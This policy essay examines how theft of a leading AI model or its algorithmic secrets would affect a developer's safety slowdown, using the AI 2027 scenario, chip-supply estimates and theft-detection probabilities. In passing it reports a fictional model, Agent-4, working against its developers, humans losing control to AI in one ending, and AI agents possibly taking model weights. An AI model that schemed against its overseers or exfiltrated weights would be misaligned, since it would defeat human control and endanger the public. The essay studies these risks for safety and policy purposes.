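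By August, DeepCent has fallen back to two months behind OpenBrain and is advancing at half its pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. The gap is a third of the original lead, but AI now does most of the research. DeepCent's AIs make its algorithmic research ten times faster, so in two months it can do what would previously have taken about 20. OpenBrain could also do far more safety work in two months than before, if its AIs speed up safety research as much and it can trust the results.

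Russia also steals algorithmic secrets in the story but gains little, because it has no major AI project in which to use them.

### How far the thief's chips go

A thief needs only a few dozen advanced chips to run one copy of a two-terabyte model. Improving the model takes many more chips, for experiments and training. A thief with less computing power than the leader can therefore have the same model and still improve it more slowly.

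Estimates of China's computing power are rough. Parrack estimated that the US has about nine times as much. Anthropic, which campaigns for tighter export controls, cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those percentages overstate the gap between the countries because they leave out the American chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years.

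Comparing countries by their total computing power can also be misleading. In *AI 2027*, American companies together have seven times as much computing power as DeepCent, but OpenBrain alone has only twice as much. If a government gives most of its country's chips to one developer, that developer may come close to matching a single American company even if the country has far fewer chips overall than the United States.

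Suppose that the thief advances at a fraction *k* of the leader's full speed, and that the leader stays paused for *t* months after the theft. The thief is then *kt* months of full-speed progress ahead. If the leader resumes at full speed,

time to catch up = *kt* / (1 − *k*)

The table assumes that the leader stays paused for six months after the theft.

| Thief's pace, compared with the leader's full speed | Thief's advantage after six months | Time the leader needs to catch up |
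|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 months | 0.7 months |
| 33% | 2 months | 3 months |
| 50% | 3 months | 6 months |
| 75% | 4.5 months | 18 months |

If the thief has few chips, the leader could finish a six-month safety project and still catch up soon afterwards. Alternatively, if the thief advances at a third of the leader's full speed, the leader could stay ahead by advancing at 40% and spending the rest of its effort on safety. During a complete pause, however, even a slow thief would overtake the leader.

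### When a stolen model can do research

The table assumes the thief's pace stays constant. If the stolen model speeds up AI research, a thief that used to advance at a third of the leader's speed might triple its pace, matching the leader's former speed. The thief would then pull ahead at that speed while the leader stayed paused.

Having fewer chips may not prevent this, because AI researchers can run on a small share of a developer's computing power. In the scenario, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of its next model, Agent-3, and another 25% for experiments. A thief with half as many chips could run the same number of copies on 12% of its computing power. A thief with a ninth as many would need 54%, which would leave much less for experiments.

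Extra copies also bring diminishing returns. When OpenBrain first runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, they do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, but OpenBrain's algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold. A thief with far fewer copies might therefore get much of the same benefit.

Anthropic is more optimistic. It argues that a lead in computing power turns into a lead in algorithms, because developers with more chips can run more experiments. If both sides have equally good AI researchers, as they might after a theft, the side with more chips could advance faster. This helps a leader that is still developing AI or can restart quickly, but not one that plans to stay paused for a year while the thief's AIs improve themselves.

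Stolen algorithmic insights also let the thief do more with the same chips. RAND warns that such a theft could give an adversary years of progress. Algorithmic efficiency usually triples each year, so two years of progress are worth about as much as nine times as many chips.

Computing power offers the least protection when the thief wants to do harm, not build a better model. In the story, the US government thinks that terrorists who obtained a smaller version of Agent-3 would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation with a biological weapon. Resuming AI development would do little to stop them.

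### Undetected thefts and false alarms

Stealing a file leaves the original in place, so the victim has to notice the copying itself. In *AI 2027*, thieves use an insider's login to copy a 2.5-terabyte model in 25 pieces from 25 servers, in under two hours. An AI monitor detects the unusual traffic the same morning.

The scenario's security supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), is less optimistic about detection. It predicts that the US government will find out about the theft within a month. Thefts of insights can go unnoticed for much longer. In the scenario, spies pass secrets to China for years before the government catches the last of them by wiretapping employees.

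A developer that misses a theft may continue its slowdown in the belief that it still leads. Let *T* be the chance that someone has stolen the model by now, before considering whether the developer has detected anything, and *d* the chance that the developer would have noticed. If it has noticed nothing, then

chance of an undetected theft = (1 − *d*)*T* / (1 − *dT*)

At a theft rate of 10% a month, *T* is 61% after nine months. A developer that would notice half of all thefts, and has seen no sign of one, should still put the chance that its model has been stolen at 44%. If it would notice 90% of thefts, the chance falls to 14%. Better detection therefore makes a slowdown safer to continue, even if it prevents no thefts.

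The thief has a good reason to keep the theft secret, because news of it might end the leader's pause. The thief could use the model for research without releasing anything. American intelligence agencies might still notice that a rival was using its chips differently or progressing unusually fast.

False alarms could also end a slowdown. Suppose the chance of theft is 1% in a given month, and a detection system catches 90% of thefts but raises a false alarm in 5% of months without a theft. About 15% of its alarms would be real, so a company that abandoned its slowdown at the first alarm would usually be responding to a false one. Commercial pressure makes this mistake more likely, because a company that regrets slowing down has a reason to believe the alarm.

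A rival's sudden progress is also hard to interpret, because it could come from theft, distillation or the rival's own research. A rival that caught up through its own work will probably keep advancing quickly, whereas a thief may struggle to improve what it stole.

Outsiders may never learn whether a theft took place. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm before 2027 that the AI agents in the July Hugging Face incident had taken OpenAI model weights. The chance that the agents took weights could be higher, because a theft can go unconfirmed. A developer could make wishful thinking less likely by deciding before a slowdown what evidence of theft would change its plans, and by letting embedded evaluators check that evidence.

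### What the victim should do

The best response to a theft depends on which danger the developer feared. Anthropic calls the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI one of the greatest threats to a successful transition to powerful AI. A theft makes that danger more urgent. Axios reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. A theft wouldn't solve either problem, so it wouldn't make full speed safer.

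Most developers have both fears, but the table separates them to show how the choice changes.

| Main fear | Thief has few chips | Thief has nearly as many chips as the leader |
|---|---|---|
| The rival | Advance slightly faster than the thief and spend the remaining effort on safety | Resume, unless the rival agrees to stop as well |
| The technology | Continue the slowdown and restrict the thief's supply of chips | Continue while seeking an agreement quickly |

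Resuming at full speed makes most sense if the leader trusts its own models and the thief could soon overtake it. If the leader doesn't trust its models, resuming means there are two dangerous projects instead of one. Suppose each project has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 10% if only the thief continues and 19% if both do. If carelessness from racing raises each project's risk to 15%, the total is about 28%.

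The best argument for resuming after a theft is that a leader more careful than the thief might get far enough ahead to stop the thief's project or protect the world from it, which could reduce the total risk. But the leader would have to make its own models safe while racing, which is what it had slowed down to avoid.

A theft could make an agreement easier to reach in one respect, because the thief would already have an equally good model and a shared limit at that level wouldn't leave it in second place. But the theft would damage trust. In *AI 2027*, the US and China both move military forces around Taiwan after China steals Agent-2. The US could still bargain with its advantage in chips. Inspectors would need to check how China used its own chips, because nobody could make it give back every copy of the weights.

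Tighter limits on chips work slowly because the thief keeps the chips it already has. Alexander quotes projections by the Institute for Progress of how much computing power the US and China would each add in 2026. In these projections, the US adds 31 times as much as China without smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allows sales of advanced chips to China.

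If the US starts with ten times as much computing power as China and doubles its own in a year, its advantage grows to about 15 times with no chip smuggling, stays at ten with the usual smuggling, and falls to 3.3 with open chip sales. Stopping smuggling only after a theft would therefore make little difference to a pause of a few months, but allowing large sales could remove much of the protection this advantage provides. Stricter limits might also provoke China. In the story, Chinese hawks want to attack Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips.

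### The two endings of *AI 2027*

By autumn 2027, OpenBrain's researchers have found signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. DeepCent is still two months behind, and opponents of a slowdown argue that stopping would give up America's lead. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4, and the story splits into two versions depending on which side wins.

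In AI 2027's race ending, OpenBrain continues to use Agent-4 after superficial fixes. China, now three months behind, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the president agrees to carry on. Humans eventually lose control to AI. The theft contributed by shortening the lead, but the US refused to pause when it was still ahead and China was asking to stop.

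In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and returns to older models it can supervise. It brings in dozens of outside researchers and trains a more transparent system, Safer-1, which speeds up AI research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By December the slowdown has eliminated OpenBrain's lead.

OpenBrain still has far more chips than DeepCent, because in November the US government forced five other American companies to sell it most of their computing power. This raised its share of the world total from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. By February 2028 OpenBrain is slowly moving ahead again, with an AI that speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's. This recovery supports the idea that a country with many more chips can lose its lead and later regain it. But the forced sale also puts enormous power in the hands of one company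 and the officials who oversee it.

China wants a mutual slowdown in this ending too, because it fears the US will build a lead that China can't overcome. The two governments fail to agree, and the US tightens its chip controls instead. DeepCent suspects its model is misaligned but thinks it can't slow down without falling further behind. The side with fewer chips therefore takes greater risks with its model, which also endangers the leader.

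In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 while OpenBrain is racing, months before the vote on whether to slow down, so neither ending shows what a theft during a slowdown would do. The slowdown ending is also meant to show how humans might plausibly stay in control, so its success can't show that slowing down would work. AI 2027 favors slowing down at the vote but doesn't recommend many of the decisions that follow.

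Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead later changed some of the assumptions in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). They judged that AI was advancing 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. They still considered 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power, though they were unsure. By one capability index, China's lag was about four months, which they thought might be too low.

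They saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, as it does in the story. They also doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached SL3, the level OpenBrain has before the theft. A real theft might therefore be easier than the fictional one, but the thief would have fewer chips unless the Chinese government stepped in.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the story by putting two American competitors only one month behind OpenBrain. In that scenario, OpenBrain would lose its lead within weeks if it paused alone, even without a theft. In *AI 2040*, the project recommends a verified agreement between the US and China. Neither ending of *AI 2027* reaches such an agreement in time to slow the race.
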